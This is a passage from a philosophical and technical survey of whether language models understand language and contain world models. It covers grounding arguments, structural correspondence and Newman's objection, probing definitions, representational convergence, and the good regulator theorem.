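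Unlike Searle, Harnad thought the right contact with the world could solve the problem. A system would connect a basic set of symbols to things it could pick out with its senses, and the other symbols could get their meaning through descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, can recognise the first zebra they see. This resembles Strevens's view that people grasp a property by being able to recognise its instances. It also allows people to understand things they have never sensed directly, as most people know Antarctica only from descriptions and pictures. A network trained only on text seems to lack even the basic set of symbols connected to things it can sense.

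Goldstein and Levinstein give two replies. First, cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes a network's activations, so a causal chain does run from cats to the network. Second, a state can represent something without being caused by it. A barometer represents a coming storm, although neither causes the other. But this kind of representation requires very little, since a network could represent storms in this sense and still treat the barometer's needle as their cause.

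An argument about names has a similar limitation. According to the causal theory of reference, associated with Saul Kripke, a name refers to a person because a chain of speakers connects it to whoever first used it. The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that names in a language model's output refer in the same way, because the model took them from human speakers. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls this strategy needlessly controversial. Even if Koch is right, successful reference is weak evidence of understanding, because a person can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he was a physicist.

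### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised a thought experiment about language models. Two people live on separate islands and talk over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, listens in and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but it has nothing useful to say when the other person wants to discuss a catapult they have invented or needs help making a weapon against an attacking bear.

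Bender and Koller hold that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, because it receives only the words. Their argument is about grounding, but they also predict a difference in behaviour. Searle's man answers perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller expected any system trained only on linguistic form to fail a sensitive enough test.

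The octopus in the story has much less to work with than a language model. It hears two people chatting, while a model's training text describes catapults and bears many times, including what happened when people built catapults or met bears. Goldstein and Levinstein add that an intelligent enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They have no firm view on whether it would represent the catapult, because the story doesn't specify what goes on inside the octopus. But they cite an experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by hidden processes. The networks' activations formed the pattern that theory predicts for an ideal reasoner's beliefs about the hidden state.

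### Meaning from roles and from training

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the premise that meaning must come from outside language. They hold that a concept gets its meaning largely from how it relates to other concepts, and they point out that many meaningful words have no identifiable referent. Their account fits a word like "Tuesday" well, because someone who knows how it relates to "Monday", "week" and "yesterday" knows nearly all of its meaning. It is less convincing for "red" or "tickle", because people would normally expect someone who understands these words to know more than how they relate to other words.

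Søgaard argues that language models learn more than relations between words. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries by comparing how two networks, each trained on a different language, arrange their words, without any example translations. He reasons that this would be impossible if each network had learned only how the words of its own language relate. But the arrangements might also match because people everywhere talk about similar things in similar ways. Søgaard claims only a weak form of reference, to another representation of the world and not to the world directly.

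Goldstein and Levinstein also acknowledge that different sets of things could have the same pattern of relations, so the pattern alone does not determine which set a network represents. Iwan Williams argues that a structural correspondence can still supply content if the system's use of it explains the system's success.

According to teleosemantic theories, what an internal state represents depends on its history. A state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and it gets that function from selection. A toad has a brain state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution preserved it because toads that had it caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this to training, which keeps the weights that reduce a network's errors. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random and training adjustments are not, because evolution and training both establish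 what counts as working properly.

The toad also illustrates a weakness in the theory. Philosophers disagree about whether its brain state represents flies or merely small dark things, since the two almost always occurred together where toads evolved. Similarly, a language model's state might represent rain, or only the kind of text in which people mention rain. Training on prediction does little to separate these possibilities, because it rewards the likely next word whether or not the sentence is true. Later training can separate them better if human raters prefer true answers.

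This may be why Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give such feedback an important role in their account of how functions fixed by training could connect a model's states to the world. Søgaard objects that a model might already be so good that the feedback left its weights unchanged. Two identical models, one given the feedback and one not, would then differ in whether their words referred to anything, which he finds absurd. But anyone who thinks that history determines function should expect such cases. Grimm's requirement of a reliable connection to the world similarly implies that two identical models could differ in whether they understand.

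### A model of the world already in the text

People with bodies and senses wrote the text that language models train on, so it is not an arbitrary set of symbols. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) propose that language already contains a collective model of the world. Each person builds an internal model by perceiving and acting, and people develop a shared language as they make sense of the world together. On this hypothesis, society encodes its members' models in text, and a language model reconstructs their structure. This would explain why arithmetic worked on the lists of numbers that simple networks trained on text used to represent words. For example, subtracting "UK" from "London" and adding "France" gave a result close to "Paris".

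Taniguchi and colleagues argue that a network must reproduce the structure of people's internal models to predict text well. That seems too strong, since a network might compress the same text in other ways. They also acknowledge that direct evidence for their hypothesis is limited. Text also leaves out much of what people know. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to describe how, so no reader could fully recover the skill from their descriptions.

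*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* defends a related view, arguing that people acquire parts of their own models from others. A system might need to act in the world to build a model, but another system could then take over that model, as a student learns geology from a textbook. The article describes this grounding as partial and indirect, and adds that having a similar model would probably not amount to genuine understanding.

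A model of the world inherited from other people also includes their mistakes. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* contrasts passing on culture with searching for truth. Children who watch an adult do a complicated procedure often copy every step, including those that make no difference to the result. This preserves useful techniques, but the children may not learn which steps matter. The article argues that language models are powerful tools for passing on culture, but that nothing in their training is designed for perception, causal inference or building theories. If everyone wrote that barometers caused storms, a system that only reproduced what people collectively believed would repeat the mistake.

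### The exchange over "instrumental knowledge"

In 2024 the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published an exchange on these questions. The psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul opened it with *From task structures to world models*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023. They grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which a system has by virtue of performing well on a wide range of tasks, and ask how much "worldly knowledge" this includes. People have worldly knowledge when they use a world model, including its causal structure, to grasp what a statement is about.

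Yildirim and Paul use the example that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. A person can work this out by imagining how the objects would move. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 about this ten times, and it answered correctly every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were as text, which works less well when the wording is rare. GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer ones can be tested the same way, by changing the words while keeping the physical situation the same and seeing whether the answer changes.

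Yildirim and Paul think worldly knowledge could come from compression. A network cannot store all its training text, and one compact way to predict what people write is to model the things they write about. They admit that believing language models do this takes a "leap of faith". The Othello network makes it more plausible, but it was trained on over a million examples from a tiny domain, and each board square had its own token, while few things in real text are labelled so neatly. An earlier study found a correlation of only about 0.2 between language models' colour representations and human colour perception. Yildirim and Paul consider this notable because colour is a simple domain that people often write about.

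They expect networks to learn as much about the world as is useful for their training tasks. A rough mental simulation can show whether spilled water will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a more detailed one. Detailed models take a lot of computation to run, so a network may have coarse models where they are good enough for prediction and fail on questions that need more detail.

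In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject Yildirim and Paul's conclusion and their use of the word "instrumental". Psychologists use the word for what people and animals learn about the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food, and they argue that predicting the next token is not knowledge of that kind. They also argue that accepting Yildirim and Paul's proposal requires three leaps of faith: that a model could become the thing it models, that a device for generating tokens could acquire causal knowledge, and that a language model is an agent.

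Goddu and colleagues illustrate the first point with maps and abacuses. A map does not know the way home, and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic, because people do the navigating and calculating. But something can be a model and still have knowledge. A laboratory mouse can be a model for human disease and know where its food is. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue that language models are scientific models of language, and report that some researchers treat them much as biologists treat model organisms. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the mouse has needs and acts on them. Their objection would then depend on the claim that language models are not agents, and the comparison with maps would add little.

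Goddu and colleagues illustrate their argument about causes with coloured lights on a wall that turn green, yellow, then red, and repeat. An observer can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the lights, or what would change the sequence. They conclude that no amount of prediction can provide the idea of making something happen, which they think people develop through goal-directed action.

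Like the barometer example, the traffic light example shows that prediction can succeed without causal knowledge. It doesn't show that a predictor could never acquire causal knowledge, especially if it reads reports of people switching traffic lights off. The psychological evidence that Goddu and colleagues cite concerns children's experience of other people's actions as well as their own, so it is compatible with learning about causes by observing. People also understand what causes eclipses without being able to move the Moon. A defender could say that this understanding extends an idea of causation that people first got from acting. That may be true of human development, but a further argument is needed to show that the idea can't be acquired any other way.

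### Meaning and social practice

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that meaning depends on a social practice rather than on what is inside a system. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following, which Kripke illustrated with an invented arithmetical operation called "quus". Quus gives the same result as plus for every pair of numbers someone has added so far, but gives 5 for any larger numbers. Nothing in that person's past sums shows that they were using plus and not quus. Fenoglio agrees with Kripke that no fact about an isolated individual settles which answer is correct for the larger numbers, and that only a shared practice of correcting one another can do so.

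He combines this with Robert Brandom's account of assertion. Someone who asserts that a bridge is safe takes on a commitment. Other people can ask for reasons, point out what follows, and hold the speaker responsible if the bridge collapses. Brandom calls keeping track of these commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping". According to Fenoglio, people assess language models' sentences in this way, but the models take no part in the assessment. Only people decide whether an output is correct, bear responsibility for it, and give it whatever standing it has. He treats understanding as a status within such a practice, so in his view an internal representation outside any practice has no meaning of its own.

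Fenoglio argues that greater ability would make no difference, because his criterion concerns a system's position among others and no behavioural evidence could meet it. He considers experiments in which models report on their own internal states with limited reliability, and replies that accurate self-reports are not commitments. He leaves open whether future institutions might give machines the position his criterion requires.

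The best objection is that internal states can be right or wrong without anyone to assess them. A toad that snaps at a drifting leaf makes a mistake and goes hungry, whether or not other toads correct it. Similarly, if a weather network's activations encode low pressure on a day when the pressure is high, its forecast will probably be wrong. In both cases the standard of correctness comes from what selection or training favoured, not from an isolated system or a conversation. Fenoglio could answer that selection covers only a limited range of cases, which leaves the problem of "quus" unsolved. But a community has also added only a limited range of numbers, so social practice seems to face the same difficulty.

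Fenoglio's argument is more persuasive about responsibility than about internal models. A firm that builds a bridge using a chatbot's advice cannot pass the blame to the chatbot, but that is little evidence of whether the chatbot has a model of the forces in the bridge.

### Systems that see and act

Many current systems take images as well as text, and some control robots or use software tools. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore call the sensory grounding objection fragile. Vision-language models process pictures and words within one network, so a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" can have related representations. Such systems could in principle meet Harnad's requirement that a basic set of symbols be tied to recognisable things, and Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained on linguistic form alone. Searle's argument is unaffected, since he had already imagined the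 man receiving symbols from a camera.

Systems that act also weaken the objection from causal learning. A coding agent is a language model that can change a line of code, run a test, see the result and try something else, which is a simple kind of intervention. If engineers train it on the results of its own attempts, it learns from the effects of its actions, at least within programming. This is close to what Goddu and colleagues said prediction could never provide.

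They might reply that the agent still has no aims of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents get their goals from a user's instructions and often begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. They consider it an open question whether such systems have beliefs and desires. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence, without assuming it has humanlike intentions. Someone who thinks understanding depends on having needs, consciousness or social responsibility can therefore deny that these systems understand.

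Contact with the world also doesn't guarantee causal understanding. The network that classified skin lesions used photographs of real skin, but it still treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer.

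## When an internal structure counts as a model of something

A railway map is useful because the lines between its dots match the tracks between the stations, even though the map looks nothing like a railway. Many philosophers and researchers think a network's activations could represent the world in the same way. They look for a structural correspondence, which is a way of pairing internal states with things outside the network so that relations among the states match relations among the things. But people can find such correspondences almost everywhere.

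### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman pointed this out in an argument against Bertrand Russell, who held that people can know only the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions. On Russell's view, someone who hears notes of different pitch can infer that the causes of those notes form a series, but not what the causes are like. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

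He started by defining exactly what it means for two groups of things to have the same structure. They do if we can pair their members one to one, so that a relation holds between two members of one group exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners. For example, someone could draw a dot for each person at a party and join two dots whenever those people know each other. The drawing would have the same structure as the party, even though being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

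A small example shows how easy this definition is to satisfy. Suppose four towns, Ashton, Barton, Carlton and Denton, lie along a railway in that order. A network that sorts pictures of fruit has a unit whose activation is 0.3 for an apple, 0.7 for a banana, 0.1 for a cherry and 0.5 for a date. We can pair each town with the fruit that shares its first letter and look for a relation among the activations that matches "has a direct line to" among the towns.

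One way to define the relation is to list the pairs it includes. Four activations form six pairs, and a relation can include or leave out each pair, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible relations. Whichever towns the railway company had connected, one of the 64 would match. Newman called a relation "fictitious" if it is only a list like this. Banning lists would not help much, though, because an ordinary relation can often match too. Here, "differs by more than 0.3" matches the railway perfectly.

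| Towns | Direct line? | Paired activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashton and Barton | Yes | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Barton and Carlton | Yes | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Carlton and Denton | Yes | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Ashton and Carlton | No | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ashton and Denton | No | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Barton and Denton | No | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.2 |

The fruit network obviously does not represent the railway. Newman's example used four objects named a, α, β and γ. Suppose a theory requires a relation that connects a to each of the others but does not connect the others to one another. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" meets that requirement, because a is a Latin letter and the rest are Greek. Newman concluded that someone who knows only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure knows only how many things the world contains. A claim about structure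 is therefore informative only if it specifies the relation.

Philosophers of science still disagree about how to answer him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* describes a proposal to count only relations that are natural or causally significant, and William Demopoulos's reply that theories can make significant claims about other relations too. Researchers who study networks can avoid the problem more easily, by choosing a relation in advance and testing it on new cases. Suppose the railway company extends the line from Denton to Exton. The activation paired with Exton would have to differ from Denton's 0.5 by more than 0.3, and from each of the other three by no more than 0.3. No number meets all these conditions, so the correspondence fails at the fifth town. If it had held for hundreds of new towns, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation, though the network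 might still make no use of the correspondence.

### Place cells and exploitation

Nicholas Shea proposes a remedy in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014). He argues that a structural correspondence can help determine what a system represents only if the system uses it. Philosophers call this "exploitation", and their usual example comes from rat brains.

Rats have neurons called place cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each place cell fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place, such as the top-right corner of a box or halfway along the left-hand wall. These firing patterns alone are only separate correlations between cells and places, and the cells are not arranged in the brain in the same order as the places. But cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, so the pattern of connections among the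 cells matches the distances among the places.

Place cells can also fire in sequence while a rat is resting or about to set off, and these sequences often correspond to routes that lead to food. Several models of route planning propose that rats use these sequences to find short routes. If one sequence reaches the cell for the food's location in four steps and another takes seven, the rat follows the four-step route. This works only because cells that activate each other stand for places that are close together. If the connections were rewired at random, the rat would set off on bad routes. On these models, the rat exploits the correspondence, since its use of the correspondence explains how it gets to the food efficiently.

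A system may exploit a correspondence with some features of its surroundings but not others. In an experiment with four connected boxes, rats learned which doors were locked, but their place cells did not respond when the experimenters locked different doors. The cells seem to map locations but not which doorways are open.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives two conditions for exploitation. Later processing must respond to the internal relation, and the system must succeed at its task because that relation matches something outside. He illustrates the first condition with an example from Shea, in which a person's neurons differ slightly in colour and the shades happen to match some relation among nearby objects. The shades represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. For the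 second condition, Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses those distances, their match with the asteroids does not help explain how the frog catches flies.

### Does a text-only model match the world or the text?

Williams applies these conditions to language models that receive only text. Bender and Koller compared such models to an octopus listening in on a telegraph cable. Researchers have found many correspondences in these models. For instance, words for similar colours produce somewhat similar activations. Williams warns that this similarity could arise without the model representing colours at all.

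The match could be a coincidence of the kind Newman described. More plausibly, the model might represent patterns in language that match the world. People write about turquoise and teal in similar contexts, partly because the two colours look alike. A network that captured only how people use these words would therefore have activations that resemble the arrangement of the colours. The resemblance would be real and would hold for new colour words, but the network would succeed because its activations match the text.

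There is some evidence that language models meet the condition about internal processing. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave models prompts that named France's capital and then asked for Poland's. In certain layers, the models added a particular list of numbers to their activations, which changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while the models were processing other prompts, it could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Often it only made the right capital more likely, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Still, Williams thinks the result suggests that the relation between the activations for a country and its capital plays some role in the network's processing.

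It is still unclear whether that relation helps because it matches political geography or because it matches how people write. Williams argues that the answer depends partly on the model's task. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but right about the word people were most likely to write next. We have to decide which of these counts as success before we can ask what explains it.

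Like the teleosemantic theories, Williams defines success by a network's history, as whatever its training has reinforced. The task of a network trained only on prediction is therefore to produce likely words. Williams thinks that giving true answers can become part of the task if engineers also train the network on human ratings of how helpful and honest its answers are.

This second claim needs some qualification, because raters who had not heard about Kraków would keep rewarding "Warsaw". The training responds directly to what raters believe, and so to the truth only when they know it. The reward depends more closely on the truth when it comes from a check that does not rely on anyone's opinion, such as running a program to see whether it works.

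A network trained only to predict likely words could still have a model of the world. To continue a story about somebody who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then choose wrong ones. It would still be predicting text, but it would succeed partly because some of its activations matched the real capitals.

Williams describes an experiment that could separate the two explanations. In many cases the city people mention most often with a country is not its capital. People write more about Sydney than about Australia's capital, Canberra, and probably more about Lagos than about Nigeria's capital, Abuja. Researchers could adjust a network's activations to match either the real capitals or the patterns of word use more closely, and see which change improved its performance more. Better performance would mean assigning higher probabilities to the words people actually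 write if the network was trained only on prediction, and giving more true answers if it was trained to answer truthfully.

Chen and colleagues did part of this experiment in 2023. They found directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude, and pushed the activations for a city towards or away from its true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams notes that the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models were trained only to predict text. The researchers also did not test a rival structure based on word use. The result therefore shows that the models use something that matches geography, but not that it is useful because it matches.

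### A definition that experimenters can test

Li and colleagues ask what a researcher would have to check before saying that a network contains a world model, in the sense of a map of the current state. They introduce their definition with an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner.

The world, W, is the living room with the robot in it. An observation function, α, turns the state of the room into the network's input, X, a camera picture. The network's earlier layers compute a function, f₁, which turns the picture into activations, Z. Its later layers compute f₂, which turns the activations into the output, Y, a set of signals to the motors. The proposed model, M, is the robot's position on a floor plan, which is much simpler than the room.

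There are two ways to get from the room to a position on the plan. Someone could measure where the robot is and mark the spot, which Li and colleagues write as the function φ₁. Or a researcher could leave the room alone and read the position off the network's activations with a probe, which they call g. The activations contain the model if both methods give the same answer:

φ₁ = g∘f₁∘α

The right-hand side is read from right to left. The camera takes a picture (α), the earlier layers turn it into activations (f₁), and the probe reads off a position (g). If the robot is two metres from the window and three metres from the door, the probe should give that position, and its reading should change to match if the robot moves. Li and colleagues expect real networks to satisfy the equation only approximately.

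The equation would mean nothing if researchers could use any functions they liked. They could pick an arbitrary g, call its output "the model", and define φ₁ to give the same result. A very complicated probe could also compute the position itself from activations that contained little more than a copy of the picture. Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ₁ to come from sets of simple functions chosen in advance. For g, the set might contain only weighted sums of activations, or only the activations of single units. When the world is too messy to describe mathematically, φ₁ can be any description that a person could reasonably understand.

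These restrictions also partly answer Newman. The fruit network matched the railway only because someone could look for a suitable relation afterwards. A researcher who has to choose a simple kind of probe beforehand and then apply it to new inputs has much less freedom. But there are still an enormous number of possible weighted sums in a network with thousands of units, so some could match a simple feature of the world by chance.

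### The sentiment unit, line by line

Li and colleagues apply the definition to the network trained on Amazon reviews, which had a unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. The table lists every part of their analysis.

| Symbol | Role | In the review network |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | The world in which people wrote the reviews, including their emotions |
| α | Observation | Writing and collecting reviews |
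| X | Input | The text of a review |
| f₁ | Earlier processing | The network's intermediate calculations |
| Z | Activations | The activations of its units |
| f₂ | Later processing | The network's final calculations |
| Y | Output | The next character |
| M | Model | The writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | Direct description of the world | A person's judgement of the sentiment |
| Allowed choices of φ₁ | Limit on that description | Anything a person can judge quickly |
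| g | Probe | The activation of the sentiment unit |
| Allowed choices of g | Limit on the probe | The activation of any single unit |

Suppose a customer writes a review complaining that a new kettle leaks. The network processes the review, and the sentiment unit takes a low value. A person reading the same review judges the customer to be unhappy. If the unit and the person also agree on most other reviews, the network has a world model by this definition, although the model is a single number.

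Li and colleagues add further tests to exclude cases where such a result would be unsurprising. They call a model *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. The sentiment unit passes easily if "equally simple" means reading a single item of the input, since no single character reveals whether a customer is happy. The test is harder if the function can score whole words, adding points for "excellent" and subtracting them for "broken". Such a function can judge many reviews correctly, so the outcome depends on which functions the researcher counts as simple. When the input and the activations differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the trained layers with a random function and trying to fit a new probe. If this fails, the trained layers probably contributed something important.

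A model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output either. If engineers had trained the network to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, it would need information about sentiment for that task. But it was trained only to predict characters, and nobody could easily tell whether a review is favourable from a prediction that the next letter is "t".

A model is *causal* if the network's output depends on it in the expected way. To state this, Li and colleagues pick out one aspect of the output, A, and a function h that extracts it. They then require

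h∘f₂ = φ₂∘g

Here A is the sentiment of the text the network writes, and h is a reader's judgement of that sentiment. The function φ₂ predicts this judgement from the sentiment unit alone. The developers tested this prediction by holding the unit at zero or one. A single character conveys no sentiment, so readers had to judge longer passages, which the network wrote one character at a time. Li and colleagues mention later work in which researchers questioned how much the unit contributes to prediction, but consider its results unclear.

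A causal model is also *complete* if it determines the whole output, so that φ₂∘g = f₂. The sentiment unit is not complete, because a customer's mood does not determine which letter follows the "k" in "the kettle". Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete model inside a system like ChatGPT, but think it may be possible for small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as clock-style addition, in which 9 + 5 gives 2.

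Finally, a model is *local* if it works only for part of the world. The sentiment unit might track the mood of product reviews but nothing recognisable in a legal contract. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most researchers can hope to find in general-purpose systems. They also point out that a network may combine a world model with heuristics, so a model that fits approximately may explain only part of what the network does.

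A model can pass the causal test without representing causes, because "causal" here describes only the effect of an activation on the output. These tests also do not rule out Williams's rival explanation. Suppose a company pays someone to praise a kettle they hate. The sentiment unit would presumably take a high value, and a person who read only the review would judge the writer to be happy. Both results would match the tone of the text but not the writer's feelings. Comparing the unit with readers' judgements therefore cannot show whether it models the customer's feelings or just the wording. Researchers would need cases where the two differ, and an independent way to find out what the customers felt.

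These criteria are also much easier to meet than those in most philosophical accounts of understanding. On Dellsén's account, someone who understands a phenomenon has a model of what depends on what. A single number for sentiment contains no information about why customers are unhappy or what would please them. Li and colleagues deliberately set such matters aside, and think that asking whether a network "understands" invites confusion. Their tests can still provide evidence about understanding, since a network could hardly use an internal model of how a kettle's parts affect each other without representing those parts.

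### When the data already contain the model

The requirement that a model be learned is harder to satisfy than it may seem, because the input can already contain something that looks like a model of the world. Li and colleagues give two examples of this.

One involves word counts. Suppose a researcher records how often each word appears near every other word in a large collection of text. "Oslo" will often appear near "Norway", and "Lima" near "Peru". Researchers have known since the 1990s that simple mathematical summaries of such counts put related words close together. The GloVe paper compared summaries like these with its own well-known method for representing words as lists of numbers, and the results were quite similar. If a network received these counts as input, a researcher might find geography in its activations that the network had merely passed along.

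A language model receives text, not a table of counts, so it has to learn these patterns during training. They might still be facts about word use, which is why Li and colleagues say that finding geographical information inside language models does not yet show a learned world model. A good test would compare a probe on the network's activations with one that predicts a city's location from word counts alone. If the two perform about equally well, the network may have added little to the counts.

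The other example comes from a theorem that the mathematician Floris Takens published around 1980. It concerns systems whose current state determines their next state by a fixed, smooth rule. If a sensor records only a pendulum's angle, a single reading leaves out the speed, which also affects where the pendulum will go next. But two readings in quick succession show roughly how fast it is moving and in which direction. Takens proved more generally that if n numbers describe a system's full state, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings of just one quantity contain a faithful copy of that state. A pendulum's state consists of two numbers, an angle and a speed, so five readings are enough.

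Suppose engineers train a network to predict a pendulum's next angle from the previous twenty. Those twenty readings already contain information about both angle and speed, so finding both in the network's activations would not show that it had discovered a hidden property of the pendulum. But the copy that Takens's theorem guarantees may be badly distorted, so a simple probe might fail to read the speed from the raw readings. If the same kind of probe fails on the readings but succeeds on the activations, the network has at least put the information into a more usable form, and its model would count as learned.

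### One reality or many sets of needs

Williams and Li and colleagues ask whether a particular network has a model of a particular thing. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that capable networks all tend towards the same model. They compare training data to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners can see of the things outside. Photographs and captions are different records of the same events, so networks trained on either might end up with the same statistical model of those events.

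To compare two networks, the researchers took a picture, listed the other pictures that produced the most similar activations in each network, and counted how many were on both lists. If each list has ten pictures and four are on both, the score for that picture is 0.4. They did this for 78 vision networks and found that the networks that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than those that performed badly. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the captions to language models. Language models that were better at predicting text also had more overlap with the vision networks.

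Huh and colleagues suggest that a network with general abilities has fewer options, because fewer internal arrangements are good enough for a hundred tasks than for one. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. They accept that this argument is limited by differences in the information that sensors supply. Touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

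Later researchers have disputed how much convergence there is. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found that chance can raise similarity scores when networks are larger or when a comparison combines scores from many layers. They estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the items, so that any remaining similarity was accidental. After they corrected for this effect, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with network size, but similarity in nearest neighbours still rose. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, this means that networks are increasingly alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction may have removed the overall trend because of how it handles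 the best match among many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question.

Networks may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. This suggests much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design. Trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input before the model reaches an answer.

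Even strong agreement between networks would not show what they represent. Two networks trained on the same photographs of skin might agree closely because both respond to rulers in the photographs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise argues that the hypothesis needs a criterion for what a representation is about, and suggests looking at how systems use their representations in tasks. This is close to what Williams means by exploitation.

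*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the similarities. "Umwelt" is a term from biology for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot, but they do not see red. Bosch and colleagues propose that a system's representations depend on its senses, body, goals and resources, so two systems will share representations to the extent that they share these constraints. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and how to catch it, and would gain nothing from a model of every particle.

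The two hypotheses disagree about what differences between systems mean. If there is one best model of reality, differences should mostly reflect mistakes or incomplete learning. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, compared with three in people, and some moths have neurons that help them steer by the stars. Standard vision networks rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. Bosch and colleagues also note that people took the photographs, chose the categories and designed the networks with human abilities in mind. The similarities that Huh and colleagues found may therefore reflect the networks' convergence on a human point of view.

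The comparison between species is weaker evidence than it looks. Huh and colleagues already allow that different sensors can lead to different representations, and their prediction is about systems that get more and more data and tasks, which moths do not. Bosch and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not represent the world as people do. They also accept that some representations may be shared very widely, since sight, touch and echolocation can all detect a solid obstacle. They suggest testing the hypotheses against each other by comparing networks that differ much more from one another, including networks trained on smell or echolocation.

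A model can be accurate even if what it represents depends on the system's needs. The usual diagram of the London Underground shows the order of the stations correctly but distorts the distances between them, while a street map gets the distances right, and each suits a different use. Similarly, a network could have a good model of a domain that differs from the one people use, and researchers who look only for human categories in its activations could miss it.

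## Theorems that capable agents must carry a model of their environment

Inspecting a network shows at most what that network contains. Some researchers have instead tried to prove that any agent competent at enough tasks must have a model of its environment, whatever its design. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to reach goals. If such a proof applied to a real system, the system's competence alone would be evidence that it has a model.

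### The good regulator theorem

The precursor to these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system, as a heating controller responds to the weather. The state and the response together determine an outcome, such as room temperature. They called regulation successful if the outcome had the lowest possible entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when the outcome is always the same.

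Conant and Ashby proved that, among the regulators that perform best, the simplest gives a single fixed response to each state. Suppose a gas heater and an electric heater warm a room equally on cold days. A controller that tosses a coin to choose between them does as well as one that always uses gas, so the coin is unnecessary. If the heaters produced different temperatures, favouring one of them would make the temperature vary less, so no optimal controller would toss the coin. Without the coin, the controller follows a fixed table: high heat when the weather is cold, low when it is mild, and off when it is hot. Conant and Ashby called such a controller a model of the weather because the table maps each state of the weather to an action.

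This is much less than their title implies. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), thought the paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismissed these as unnecessarily complex. The table can also have the same entry in every row. In a very well insulated room, the best setting might never change, and a heater stuck on that setting would count as a model of the weather. A heater that kept the room at exactly 40°C would also count as a perfect regulator, since entropy measures only consistency.

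The premises rarely hold in practice either. The regulator must see the system's exact state, as *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out, whereas real thermometers lag. The original proof also assumes that the state and the response together determine the outcome, but people open windows. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes that assumption. The conclusion applies only to optimal regulators, and most real controllers are not optimal.

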